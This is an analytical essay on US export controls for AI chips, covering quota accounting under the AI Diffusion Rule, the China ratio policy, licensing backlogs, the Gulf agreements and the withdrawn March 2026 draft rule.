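Within hours of the announcement on November 16, two Singapore ministries said they were studying the measure, talking to affected companies, and asking the United States how Singapore companies could keep "trusted access" to chips. Their statement called the country a "trusted international business hub" (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*) and said Singapore did not condone companies using their ties to it to evade other countries' laws. The next day Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, said there was still a strong basis for cooperation with Washington (Ng 2026,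 *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). Singapore's home affairs ministry had already complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations despite repeated requests.

Malaysia has more construction at stake. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on November 18 that operators should comply with the US rules. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that Johari was also seeking clarification from Washington and planned to notify 117 approved data center projects once Malaysia officially received the requirements.

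Two weeks later, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim took a firmer position, accepting the rule for American companies but rejecting limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Accepting the rule for American companies is a small concession, because those companies need no license. The limits he rejected make up most of the rule, and Malaysia cannot waive them, because the license requirement binds whoever ships or transfers the chips. The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) reports that by December 6 Anwar had told two ministers to meet chipmakers and assess the damage, and that tens of thousands of jobs could be affected.

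Governments have a further reason for caution. BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule, and lists what it might do to them:

- restrict imports from the country
- require new licenses for advanced chips
- downgrade the country's standing in US export controls generally
- put the people and companies involved on the Entity List, or temporarily ban exports to them

An economy that sells a lot to the United States could lose far more from import restrictions than from losing access to some AI servers. But BIS commits only to considering these steps, and "tolerate" is vague. Singapore can fairly point out that it opened an investigation and asked for American help. If Washington punished it anyway, other governments would have less reason to start their own investigations.

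Joining an American technology coalition does not exempt a country from the license requirement either. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure among friendly countries. Singapore signed the founding declaration, and 11 months later BIS put the country on the list of five. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026 and are still D:4 countries. Membership might help a government in negotiations with Washington or when officials weigh a license application, but the declaration is not binding and gives nobody a right to chips.

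## Setting, counting and using up a quota

In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS used four ceilings to set how large the quotas would be for the countries it had decided needed them, and what would count against those quotas. No government has yet published a more detailed plan for rationing AI chips. BIS never enforced the plan, so nobody knows how quickly a country would have used up its share, but the text shows how the accounting would have worked and where it would probably have gone wrong.

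### The four ceilings

| Who faced the limit | Ceiling | How BIS would have measured it |
|---|---|---|
| A quota country | 790 million TPP | One total for 2025–2027 |
| A national validated end user | 633 million TPP, rising to 5.064 billion | Chips in place in one country in a given quarter |
| A universal validated end user | 25% outside partner countries, 7% in any one of those countries, and for US companies no more than 50% abroad | Share of the company's own computing power |
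| A buyer using the exemption for small orders | 26.9 million TPP | Chips received in a calendar year |

Every quota country got the same 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. India has more than 1.4 billion people and Luxembourg has fewer than 700,000, so Luxembourg's quota allowed about 2,000 times as much computing power per person as India's.

A government could have raised its country's quota by up to 100%, to 1.58 billion TPP, by assuring Washington that it would protect the chips. Exporters could have prompted talks about these assurances by naming foreign officials for BIS to contact. BIS listed no countries with a higher quota when it published the rule.

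BIS kept the quota low to limit diversion and to push large buyers into becoming validated end users, data center operators that it approves in advance. BIS also expected buyers under the quota to be able to develop any AI model "short of the frontier". That expectation was plausible for 2025 but much less so for 2027, because the quota stayed the same while frontier clusters grew.

**National validated end users.** These operators needed a separate approval for each country, and BIS raised their ceiling on a published schedule:

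| Period | Ceiling per company in each country, million TPP | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| All of 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

From the second quarter of 2026, the ceiling would have risen by 791 million TPP each quarter, slightly more than a country's entire quota for three years.

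BIS meant the ceiling to stay about 12 months behind the largest training clusters, so moving its schedule back a year shows that it expected those clusters to have about 120,000 H100s at the start of 2025 and 320,000 a year later. The first figure was already low, as xAI had about 200,000 Nvidia GPUs at its Memphis site by early 2025. Approved operators would therefore have been further behind than BIS intended. Because the ceiling stayed flat through 2027, the planned one-year gap would have grown to nearly two years by December 2027.

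The ceiling also applied to each company separately. Two approved operators in neighboring buildings could have held 10 billion TPP between them in 2027. BIS addressed the risk of operators pooling their chips through a separate condition, which barred them from training the most advanced closed models outside the partner countries without permission.

**Universal validated end users.** Companies from partner countries could get one approval covering most of the world. BIS limited the share of their chips they could put in each place, instead of the number. An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of 2 million H100s, including those of its parents and subsidiaries, would have had to keep at least 1 million in the United States. It could have put up to 500,000 (25%) in quota countries, with no more than 140,000 in any one of them, which is nearly three times that country's own quota.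 It would have needed at least four such countries to reach 500,000.

The shares suited very large companies. A cloud company with 20,000 H100s could have installed only 1,400 in Malaysia under a universal approval. It could instead have applied for a national approval there, which had a much higher ceiling.

**Small orders.** Buyers could receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license if neither they nor their ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS considered this far too little to train an advanced model, but it equals about 1,700 H100s, which would be enough for most universities and hospitals.

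### One order through the ledger

Suppose a telephone company in Sarovia, an invented quota country, wants 2,000 GB300-class GPUs. At 60,000 TPP each, the order comes to 120 million TPP, well above the exemption, so the seller has to apply for a license.

The seller attaches a purchase order or an equally firm contract for the actual quantity. The contract can be conditional on BIS's approval. The seller also enters the order's total TPP on the form. The application covers only Sarovia, because each quota country needs a separate one.

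BIS then checks Sarovia's running total. Suppose BIS has already licensed 640 million TPP. The order, at 120 million, fits within the remaining 150 million, so officials start from a presumption of approval. If they grant the license, they add the 120 million to the total before any chips ship. The license normally covers no more than the quantity on the purchase order, and the seller has one year to ship instead of the usual four.

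BIS promised to publish each country's total on its website, so other buyers could see that Sarovia had 30 million TPP left. A university that wanted 1,000 of the same GPUs would need twice that. The rule doesn't specify whether officials would approve half the order or refuse all of it, but the university could avoid the problem by ordering 500, and its license would then fill the quota. After that, BIS would review further applications under a "policy of denial", which is firmer than a presumption of denial because applicants aren't invited to argue for an exception.

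Sarovia's ledger might look like this, in millions of TPP:

| Event | Size | Added to the total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier licenses | 640 | 640 | 640 |
| Telephone company's license for 2,000 GPUs | 120 | 120 | 760 |
| Hospital group buys 400 GPUs under the exemption | 24 | 0 | 760 |
| Approved national operator installs 10,000 GPUs | 600 | 0 | 760 |
| Server factory imports 5,000 GPUs and exports them in servers | 300 | 0 | 760 |
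| University's license for 500 GPUs | 30 | 30 | 790 |
| Telephone company scraps 300 licensed H100s | 4.7 | −4.7 | 785.3 |

After delivery, Sarovia would have about 1.4 billion TPP of controlled chips, nearly 80% more than the ledger shows. It would also have the chips that arrived before 2025, which never counted against the quota.

BIS explicitly said that chips for national validated end users and chips imported under the manufacturing exception didn't count toward a quota. For small orders this is only implied, because BIS planned to count quota use by adding up licenses and these orders didn't need one.

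It is less clear whether the quota would have applied to a German company seeking an ordinary license for a data center in Poland. The regulation sets a presumption of approval for companies from partner countries, such as Germany, and does not mention a quota in that provision. But it also sets a quota for shipments to countries outside the partner list, such as Poland. In its introduction to the rule, BIS describes the quota as applying to buyers headquartered outside the partner countries, which suggests that the German company would have been exempt. BIS would still have counted everything licensed to Poland, so the German order might have used up quota that Polish companies needed, even though the order itself was not subject to the limit.

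### Credit for scrapped and missing chips

The last line of Sarovia's ledger depends on a credit for attrition. BIS wrote that chips would stop counting toward a quota after loss, damage, failure, relocation or resale. The credit would have helped countries replace old chips with newer ones, since scrapping 300 H100s would free enough TPP in the quota for 79 GB300-class GPUs.

Resale is probably on the list because it could cause double counting. If the telephone company sold its servers to a Sarovian bank, that sale would be an in-country transfer and might need a new license. BIS would then count the same chips twice toward the total unless it removed them from the seller's account.

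Giving credit for lost chips is stranger because the rule, read literally, would reward a country for failing to guard them. If 5,000 GPUs disappeared from a Sarovian warehouse and turned up in China, Sarovia would get 300 million TPP of its quota back. BIS could have refused credit for suspicious losses, but it did not.

BIS also gave ordinary buyers no way to claim the credit. Validated end users had to report their chips twice a year, including any they had lost, scrapped or sold, but ordinary license holders did not. For country quotas, the credit appears only in BIS's introduction, not in the regulation. BIS also provided no credit for licenses that expired before the seller shipped anything. Because BIS counted chips when it licensed them, a canceled order could have used up quota until someone persuaded officials to correct the total.

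### A three-year total or a yearly one

BIS gave two incompatible descriptions of how it would add up licenses. In the introduction, it said it would total the TPP licensed to each country "in a given calendar year", but in the regulation, it said it would total licenses cumulatively from 2025. By the end of 2027, a country could have received 2.37 billion TPP under the yearly count (790 million in each of three years), but only 790 million under the cumulative count.

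The cumulative reading is almost certainly right. The text of a regulation normally prevails over its introduction, and elsewhere in the introduction BIS calls the 790 million a maximum for the whole period. The mention of a calendar year looks like a drafting error, perhaps left over from an earlier version.

BIS called the quota a limit on a country's "installed base", the chips in place at a given time, but planned to measure it by adding up licenses, which record permission to send chips. The two figures agree only if every licensed chip arrives, no other chips arrive, and someone reports every chip that leaves or breaks. A license total is much easier to keep because BIS issues the licenses itself. To know the installed base, it would have needed regular inventories from every buyer in about 150 countries.

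The difference might not have mattered much by 2027, since few data centers scrap AI chips within three years. It would have mattered more later. If a country had filled its quota in 2025, many of the chips recorded against that quota would have worn out by 2030, and BIS had not decided how to treat them.

The starting date left another gap. BIS said it would count exports starting January 13, 2025, but exporters did not have to follow the new license requirement until May 15. Before then, a seller could ship to Poland without a license, so buyers who expected to run short had four months to stock up. BIS would probably have missed these shipments because it planned to count exports using the purchase orders in license applications.

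### A quota set as a ratio

In its January 2026 policy for China and Macau, BIS tied the permitted quantity to American purchases. To get case-by-case review for a chip such as the H200, an exporter must show that:

TPP shipped to China and Macau ≤ 50% of TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States

Both sides of the formula cover the same product over the same period, from its first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the license application. All H200s have the same TPP, so in practice the formula compares numbers of chips. If American data centers had received 600,000 H200s, China could receive 300,000.

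Setting this kind of limit doesn't require a forecast of how fast AI will grow. A company can't design a weaker chip just for China and sell it under this policy, because a chip with no American sales has a ceiling of zero. BIS also restricted the policy to chips already on sale in the United States in January 2026. The ceiling for each of those chips will stop growing as American buyers move on to newer models, but it won't fall, because scrapped chips stay in the American total.

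Each product has its own ceiling, so buyers in China could take half the American volume of the H200 and also half that of AMD's MI325X. The formula does not limit total computing power in China. If American companies had bought enough of these chips, half could still be enough for several very large clusters. The ratio does ensure that China gets fewer of each approved chip than the United States does, and American companies can also buy newer chips that China can't.

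The count covers every seller's shipments of a product, which may make it difficult for sellers other than the product's designer. A server maker that applied to export H200s would need to know how many Nvidia and everyone else had shipped to each country. Nvidia knows this for its own sales, but it might not want to share the figures with customers, and it might not know where all of their servers went.

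### Putting American buyers first

The January 2026 policy also protects American customers' supply. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any existing or new American order for its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. This condition covers all of the company's advanced chips, so Nvidia could not fill Chinese orders for H200s if that delayed newer GPUs for an American cloud company. The exporter must also certify that the sale will not divert foundry capacity from chips for American users that are made with similar or more advanced manufacturing.

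Taken strictly, this condition could block almost any sale during a shortage, because TSMC could have used the wafers in H200s for something else, and American companies have been buying nearly everything they can get. The phrase "normal lead times" gives exporters some room, since a buyer that already waits nine months has not been delayed if it still waits nine months.

The foundry condition also protects the wrong part of the supply chain. AI chips use a far larger share of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory than of its advanced logic dies, but BIS does not mention packaging or memory. A shortage of either would matter only if it delayed an American order, and BIS would depend largely on the exporter to report the delay. BIS says it will routinely check exporters' certifications but does not explain how.

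Members of Congress had wanted to put a similar priority into law through the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chip sellers to offer their products to American buyers before they could get a license to sell to China and other arms-embargoed countries. The Senate added it to its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025, over Nvidia's objections, but negotiators left it out of the final bill that December. BIS's conditions, issued a month later, achieve part of what the act intended, but are weaker in that BIS can change them without a vote.

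### What has reached China

In July 2026 more Chinese buyers had US licenses for Nvidia's H200, but deliveries were still negligible, according to Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026). The first H200s went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, after Beijing began approving imports case by case. Each company's US license was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

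The last detail is odd because BIS's January policy offers case-by-case review only for users in China or Macau and keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centers elsewhere. If the report is right, BIS either approved those sales despite the presumption or licensed chips for China that Beijing then kept out.

Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, also pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people quoted anonymously in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Such pressure would weaken, in practice, a condition that takes time to check, such as sufficient American supply.

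Nvidia's sales to China of licensed Hopper products, which include the H200, then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. That was about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue it reported for the quarter. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping these products to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

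They were still large by the standards of the AI Diffusion Rule. At $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s, or about 1.3 billion TPP. At $40,000 a chip, to allow for servers and other equipment, it would still buy about 950 million TPP. China therefore probably bought more licensed computing power in three months than BIS had planned to allow Poland in three years.

The 50% ceiling probably did not stop the sales. For 80,000 chips to reach it, American customers must have bought no more than 160,000 H200s. Nvidia sold more than $10 billion of H200s worldwide in one quarter of 2024, and much of that went to American cloud companies. Decisions by Beijing, Washington or Nvidia are more likely explanations.

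### First come, first served

The AI Diffusion Rule had no method for dividing a country's quota among buyers. BIS would have approved qualifying orders until the total reached 790 million TPP. One order for 13,000 GB300-class GPUs, enough for a single large data center, could have used nearly all of the quota and left universities and smaller companies to rely on the exemption.

Sellers would have had a lot of influence over which buyers got quota first, because the exporter normally applies for the license and, when chips are scarce, also chooses which customers to supply. In a small country, Nvidia could have determined which buyers came first by choosing whose license applications to file.

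Publishing the balance would have made planning easier, but it would also have prompted buyers to rush when a quota was running low. The European Union had this problem after it agreed to limits on Chinese textiles in June 2005. Importers hurried to bring in goods before the quotas filled, and by late August tens of millions of garments were stuck at European ports. Chip buyers would have had a stronger reason to hurry. A clothing importer could wait for the next year's quota, but a country that used up its 790 million TPP in 2025 might have had to wait until 2028.

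BIS guarded against hoarding by requiring a purchase order, so a company couldn't reserve quota for a vague future project, and by generally limiting licenses to one year. Storing unused chips is also expensive when a newer model may appear within a year or two. But conditional orders left a loophole. If canceling an order cost little, a company could sign a contract, get the license, and then decide whether it wanted the chips. Meanwhile, the license used up quota that others could have had. Requiring a non-refundable deposit, or automatically crediting expired licenses back to the quota, would have fixed most of this.

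### Splitting orders

The exemption for small orders gave buyers a reason to split up large purchases. To keep them from splitting orders among subsidiaries, BIS applied the annual limit of 26.9 million TPP to the ultimate parent company, so all of a group's subsidiaries shared it. BIS also excluded sales through distributors from the exemption. Buyers had to certify that they were within the limit, and exporters had to notify BIS before shipping orders of about 3.2 million TPP (roughly 200 H100s) or more.

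These checks depended heavily on the buyer's honesty. No seller could see what other sellers had shipped, and exporters had up to 30 days after a shipment to send BIS the certificate. Ten companies with no visible common owner could each have bought the maximum every year from 2025 to 2027. Together they would have received 807 million TPP without a license, more than the country's whole quota.

BIS also let an owner headquartered in a partner country count leased chips against the limit of the company operating them instead of its own. That makes sense if an American bank finances servers for ten Brazilian hospitals. But the bank could also finance servers for ten small companies that all rent their capacity to one customer, who could then use chips counted against ten separate allowances of 26.9 million TPP each.

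A lower exemption would make splitting orders harder but would bring more ordinary buyers into the license system. BIS could instead have kept the exemption and counted small orders against the country's quota, since it was already collecting the certificates. That seems better if the goal is to limit a country's total. BIS seems to have cared more about large clusters, for which hundreds of chips in scattered offices are a poor substitute.

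### Keeping a ceiling up to date

The ceiling for national validated end users rose for two years and then stopped, and the country quota never rose at all.

A percentage cap grows with the company, so a cloud company that doubles its computing power may also double the amount it puts in one quota country under the 7% cap. But the cap sets no absolute limit. A company that grew fast enough could have built a cluster in Malaysia large enough to train a frontier model while staying below 7%, which is what BIS wanted to prevent with the schedule for national operators.

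A government could combine the two by setting a ceiling as a fraction of the largest known training cluster and recalculating it every quarter. That would keep the 12-month gap that BIS wanted without a three-year forecast. But it would require reliable figures on private clusters, which companies might object to revealing. Buyers would also lose some predictability, because a data center takes years to plan and they would not know its exact limit in advance.

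### Auctions and trading

Economists have long recommended auctioning import quotas instead of granting them first come, first served, and New Zealand auctioned some import licenses in the 1980s. For chips, an auction would end the race to apply first and give the quota to whoever valued it most. It would also raise money that otherwise goes to sellers, who can charge more when a quota makes their product scarce.

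There are serious legal obstacles to auctioning export permits. The Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging fees for license applications, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Congress could change the act, but an auction would probably still face a constitutional challenge. It would also favor rich companies unless officials reserved part of the quota for universities and public agencies.

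Letting countries trade quota would help with the problem that they all get the same amount. Luxembourg could sell part of its 790 million TPP to India, which would use it sooner. But the quotas of roughly 150 countries add up to about 118 billion TPP, or 7.5 million H100s, and most of those countries would never come close to their limit without trading. If they could sell what they didn't need, far more of the total would be used to buy chips. BIS would have to cut the quotas to keep the same level of control. It would also still have to vet every new buyer, so buying TPP would not give a country the right to a license.

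## Licenses, approved operators and deals between governments

A company that wants 20,000 AI chips for a data center in Abu Dhabi can get permission in three ways. Its supplier can apply for a license for the order, BIS can approve the company in advance, or the company's government can negotiate access with the US government. All three remained available after the AI Diffusion Rule's quotas ended, and since May 2025 the largest foreign projects have depended on negotiation.

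### How an ordinary license works

The exporter applies through BIS's online system. The application describes the chips, states their quantity and value, and names the buyer, any intermediaries and the companies that will receive and use the chips. BIS estimates that submitting an application takes 29.7 minutes. That estimate can't cover much of the preparation, which for an H200 sale to China includes a laboratory test and a count of American purchases.

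The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then has nine days for a first review, according to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It may refer the application to the departments of Defense, Energy and State, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the case goes to an interagency Operating Committee and then, if necessary, to a more senior one. BIS must decide the case or send it to the president within 90 days, according to its *Procedures for processing license applications*. A few kinds of delay don't count toward that limit, such as time spent waiting for the applicant to answer a question.

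Officials rarely refuse a license outright, so for most exporters delay is a greater risk than denial. BIS denied only 2% of applications in fiscal 2023, according to JCtrans' *U.S. Export Licensing Backlog Delays AI Chip and High-Tech Equipment Shipments*, and approved 85%, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026).

License applications now take longer to process. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023, in an average of 38 days. Its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* gives about 30,500 applications and 62 days for calendar year 2025, and notes that a 43-day government shutdown slowed the work. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July, Senator Elizabeth Warren blamed the agency's current leadership for the delays. She has a point about volume,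 but the average had already reached 60 days in 2024, before that leadership took over.

At 30,500 applications a year and an average of 62 days each, BIS would have had about 5,200 applications open at any time in 2025, compared with about 4,000 in fiscal 2023. The true number is probably higher, because the average covers only applications that BIS finished. A difficult case that officials set aside for a year doesn't affect the average until they decide it.

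That may partly explain why exporters report much worse delays. In CSIS's survey, conducted between January and March 2026, 56% of firms reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and only 22% reported averages within the legal limit. Only 31 firms gave substantive answers. CSIS recruited them through trade associations, and about two-thirds were in the semiconductor industry, so the survey is weak evidence about BIS's work as a whole. But it covers the kind of exporter that would have to use a chip licensing system. Several respondents said that applications for certain countries, mainly China, seemed to be stuck at the last stage, waiting for policy guidance from BIS's leaders.

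Chip licenses for allies were also slow, taking an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for countries such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, according to industry data cited by Transport Topics. A bipartisan bill, described in House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*, would direct BIS to decide within 90 days. The regulations already require this, so the bill's reporting requirements and audit would probably matter more.

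### If every export needed a license

Nobody knows how many applications worldwide licensing would produce, but a rough estimate shows what the number depends on. Suppose buyers outside the United States spend $100 billion a year on AI servers, a little under a quarter of Nvidia's current annual rate of data center revenue. At $40,000 per GPU, including its share of the server:

| Orders | Total value | Average order | Applications a year |
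|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $80 billion | 1,000 GPUs | 2,000 |
| Small | $20 billion | 50 GPUs | 10,000 |
| Small, if orders are smaller still | $20 billion | 10 GPUs | 50,000 |

If small orders were for 50 GPUs each, BIS would receive 12,000 more applications, an increase of about 40% over the total it processed in 2025. If they were for 10 GPUs each, its workload would nearly triple. Exempting small orders would leave only the 2,000 large ones, an increase of about 7%. These figures assume one application per sale, but servers that pass through several countries on their way to the buyer could need more than one unless the manufacturing exception covered them.

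So an exemption for small orders is almost necessary, but the larger orders that remain would still be hard to review. An application for 10 GPUs at a university may need little more than a check of the buyer, while one for a large data center raises questions about its owners, customers, guards and host government.

### Approving an operator in advance

Under the validated end user program, BIS examines an operator once, and exporters can then ship approved items to that operator without a license for each order. BIS started the program in 2007 for trusted factories in China and opened it to data centers in October 2024. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*, BIS aims to ensure high security standards at data centers and reduce paperwork for exporters.

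BIS can ask an operator for details of its customers, security and compliance procedures, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). To qualify, the operator also needs the host country's government to assure the US government that the technology will be safe there.

The AI Diffusion Rule made the conditions stricter. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* explains that approval would have depended on both the operator's nationality and the data center's location. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country could not have qualified. Other operators would have had to protect their systems to FedRAMP High, the strictest US government standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data. They would also have had to guard the buildings, vet staff and report twice a year on the chips they held.

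No data center operator appears to have announced obtaining either the 2024 status or the stricter version. The best-known holders were chip factories in China, including those of Samsung and SK Hynix. In September 2025 BIS withdrew the status from three chipmakers there, with about four months' notice. BIS expected about 1,000 more license applications a year as a result, according to PRIA's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*.

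A data center would save fewer license applications than a chip factory, because factories constantly buy tools, spare parts and materials, whereas a data center mostly buys servers in a few large batches. The main benefit for a data center operator is that it can secure land, power and chips knowing that its suppliers are allowed to ship, though BIS could later reverse that decision.

### The Gulf agreements

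In May 2025 the United States reached agreements on AI with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. The UAE plans a 5-gigawatt cluster of data centers in Abu Dhabi, starting with 1 gigawatt, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). One gigawatt could run about 500,000 GB300-class GPUs if each uses 2 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling.

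The two governments have published few chip numbers, and the ones in circulation describe different things: hopes, permissions and actual machines.

| | Planned or promised | Licensed | Reported in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 (press reports, May 2025) | G42: up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent (November 2025). Microsoft: equivalent of 60,400 A100s (September 2025) | Microsoft: equivalent of 21,500 A100s (November 2025) |
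| Saudi Arabia | Several hundred thousand Nvidia GPUs over five years for the state-backed company Humain, starting with 18,000 GB300s (May 2025) | Humain: up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent (November 2025) | No official figure |

The A100 is an Nvidia chip from 2020 with less than a third of the H100's TPP, so Microsoft's numbers look larger than they are. G42's license covered 35,000 chips, about a third of the 100,000 it was reportedly going to receive each year. Those 35,000 chips still came to 2.1 billion TPP, more than two and a half times the whole country's basic quota under the AI Diffusion Rule.

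Export control law keeps most license information confidential, so outsiders seldom learn how many chips arrive. The number of chips licensed is a poor guide to the number delivered. In November 2026 a House committee released records showing that BIS had approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026. EconoTimes, in *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), reports that the records marked all of them "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia's later sales to China suggest that only a small part of that total was delivered.

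Washington asked for investment as well as security commitments. The White House said in May 2025 that the UAE would invest in, build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. The Tom's Hardware article *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth* reports that licenses for Nvidia and the American chip designer Cerebras to ship to the two Gulf countries required dollar-for-dollar investment in the United States. Officials therefore had to negotiate each case instead of using a standard form.

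If the 35,000 GPUs cost $40,000 each including servers, G42's license would require about $1.4 billion of investment in the United States. Unlike someone paying a tax, the investor owns what it buys and may earn a good return. The condition may cost almost nothing for an Emirati fund that already planned to invest in American companies, but a government with little capital to spare would find it much harder to meet.

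The security terms are less clear. BIS's annual report mentions "strong security conditions" but doesn't list them. When the Commerce Department announced the November 2025 licenses, it said G42 and Humain had to meet strict security and reporting requirements. Morgan Lewis notes that some Emirati companies have already built compliance systems to meet American demands for physical security, cybersecurity and preventing diversion, and expects Washington to judge other companies in the region by the same standard.

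### What the July 2026 rule gives G42

*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) took effect on July 10 and moved the UAE from Country Group D:4 to A:5, alongside close allies. That change alone would have ended the license requirement for AI chips, so BIS wrote a separate requirement for the UAE and exempted the buyers on a new list.

BIS did not make G42 a validated end user. The new list lets G42 and Core42, its cloud computing business, receive advanced AI chips without a license. The list also covers:

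- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

The company that receives the chips and everyone who will use them must be on the list, but a distributor between them need not be.

The rule doesn't limit how many chips G42 may receive, although private agreements may, and it states no security conditions specific to the company. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, G42 could have applied to become a national validated end user, which would have limited it to about 4.3 billion TPP in the UAE at the end of 2026. G42 must still follow BIS's other restrictions, including those on prohibited uses and users, so it can't, for example, pass the chips to a Chinese military laboratory.

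G42's permission expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS issues a further notice. In its introduction to the rule, BIS says G42 and Core42 will have to apply to stay on the list if they fail to "become U.S. companies" by that date. As Morgan Lewis points out, BIS doesn't define the phrase. It might mean moving a headquarters, creating an American parent or selling a majority stake to American investors, and these would have very different effects on who controls the chips. The regulation doesn't mention the condition, so read literally, it would end the permission on April 6 even if G42 had become American, unless BIS acted first.

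Other companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, half the average wait for an ordinary license, and consults the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser first. BIS also intends to look favorably on license applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, but MGX's suppliers still have to apply.

BIS expects the whole rule to save only about 50 license applications a year. But one application may cover tens of thousands of chips, so for buyers of this size, the number of applications is a poor measure of a permission's value.

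Warren's letter criticized BIS for giving G42 this access despite reported concerns that technology might reach China. She also said that Emirati officials and entities had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in Trump family cryptocurrency ventures. That doesn't show the investments influenced the rule, but BIS has published no terms that would let outsiders check whether G42 met a standard open to other companies.

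### The March 2026 draft

The Commerce Department tried to extend the Gulf approach worldwide. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) described a draft that would require companies to get US permission for almost all AI chip exports. Alper and Nellis, reporting for Reuters, described stricter conditions for larger installations.

The two accounts are consistent, since Bloomberg described how widely the license requirement would apply and Reuters described what buyers would have to do to satisfy it. Even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a license, but it could be exempt if the seller and buyer accepted certain controls. The table converts the steps into TPP, assuming GB300-class GPUs.

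| Size of purchase | Reported condition | Computing power | Compared with the 2025 country quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 chips | Exemption if the exporter monitors the chips and the buyer uses software that prevents clustering | Up to 60 million TPP | Up to 8% |
| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government | Up to 6 billion TPP | Up to 7.6 times |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by US export control officials | Up to 12 billion TPP | Up to 15 times |
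| 200,000 or more | Investment in American AI data centers, or security guarantees | At least 12 billion TPP | At least 15 times |

The last column compares a threshold with a cap. At the 12 billion TPP threshold, a buyer's government would have had to offer more, but Reuters reported no fixed maximum, so a country could in principle have bought as much as Washington was willing to approve.

The anti-clustering software addressed order splitting, the main weakness of the 2025 exemption for small orders. Chips pooled from several orders would be far less useful for training a large model if they couldn't link to each other, unless someone removed the software. It would also make the chips less useful to an honest buyer who wanted to expand.

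The draft's steps were based on the number of chips instead of TPP, a change for the worse because it favored buyers of the most powerful chips. The reported steps also don't make clear whether officials would have added together the chips in several data centers with the same owner.

An industry source told Axios that the draft was "diffusion 2.0". Like the AI Diffusion Rule, the draft would have applied worldwide, but it would have treated allies differently. Germany, which had no quota under the rule, might have had to give assurances or offer investment under the draft. Polish buyers would have faced the same conditions as German ones, and might have obtained far more chips than Poland's quota allowed.

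Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* reported that the 129-page draft was BIS's sixth version and that it had left the Commerce Department, a step that requires the Secretary's signature. A White House official said the draft reflected neither what President Trump had said on export controls nor the administration's policy of encouraging exports. The Commerce Department publicly defended the draft, saying the department wanted to formalize the Gulf agreements, not revive the Biden administration's rule.

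The administration withdrew the draft on March 13. The official notice gave no reason, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026), and an administration official called the discussions preliminary. The most likely reason is White House opposition, which officials had voiced just before the withdrawal, but nobody in the administration publicly confirmed that this was the reason. On July 14, four days after the UAE rule took effect, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morgan Lewis.

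### The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program to carry out the policy the White House official was defending. The program promotes "full-stack" packages, which combine chips and servers with cloud services, AI models, security and applications. Groups of companies propose packages for particular countries or regions, and the government can support the ones it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help.

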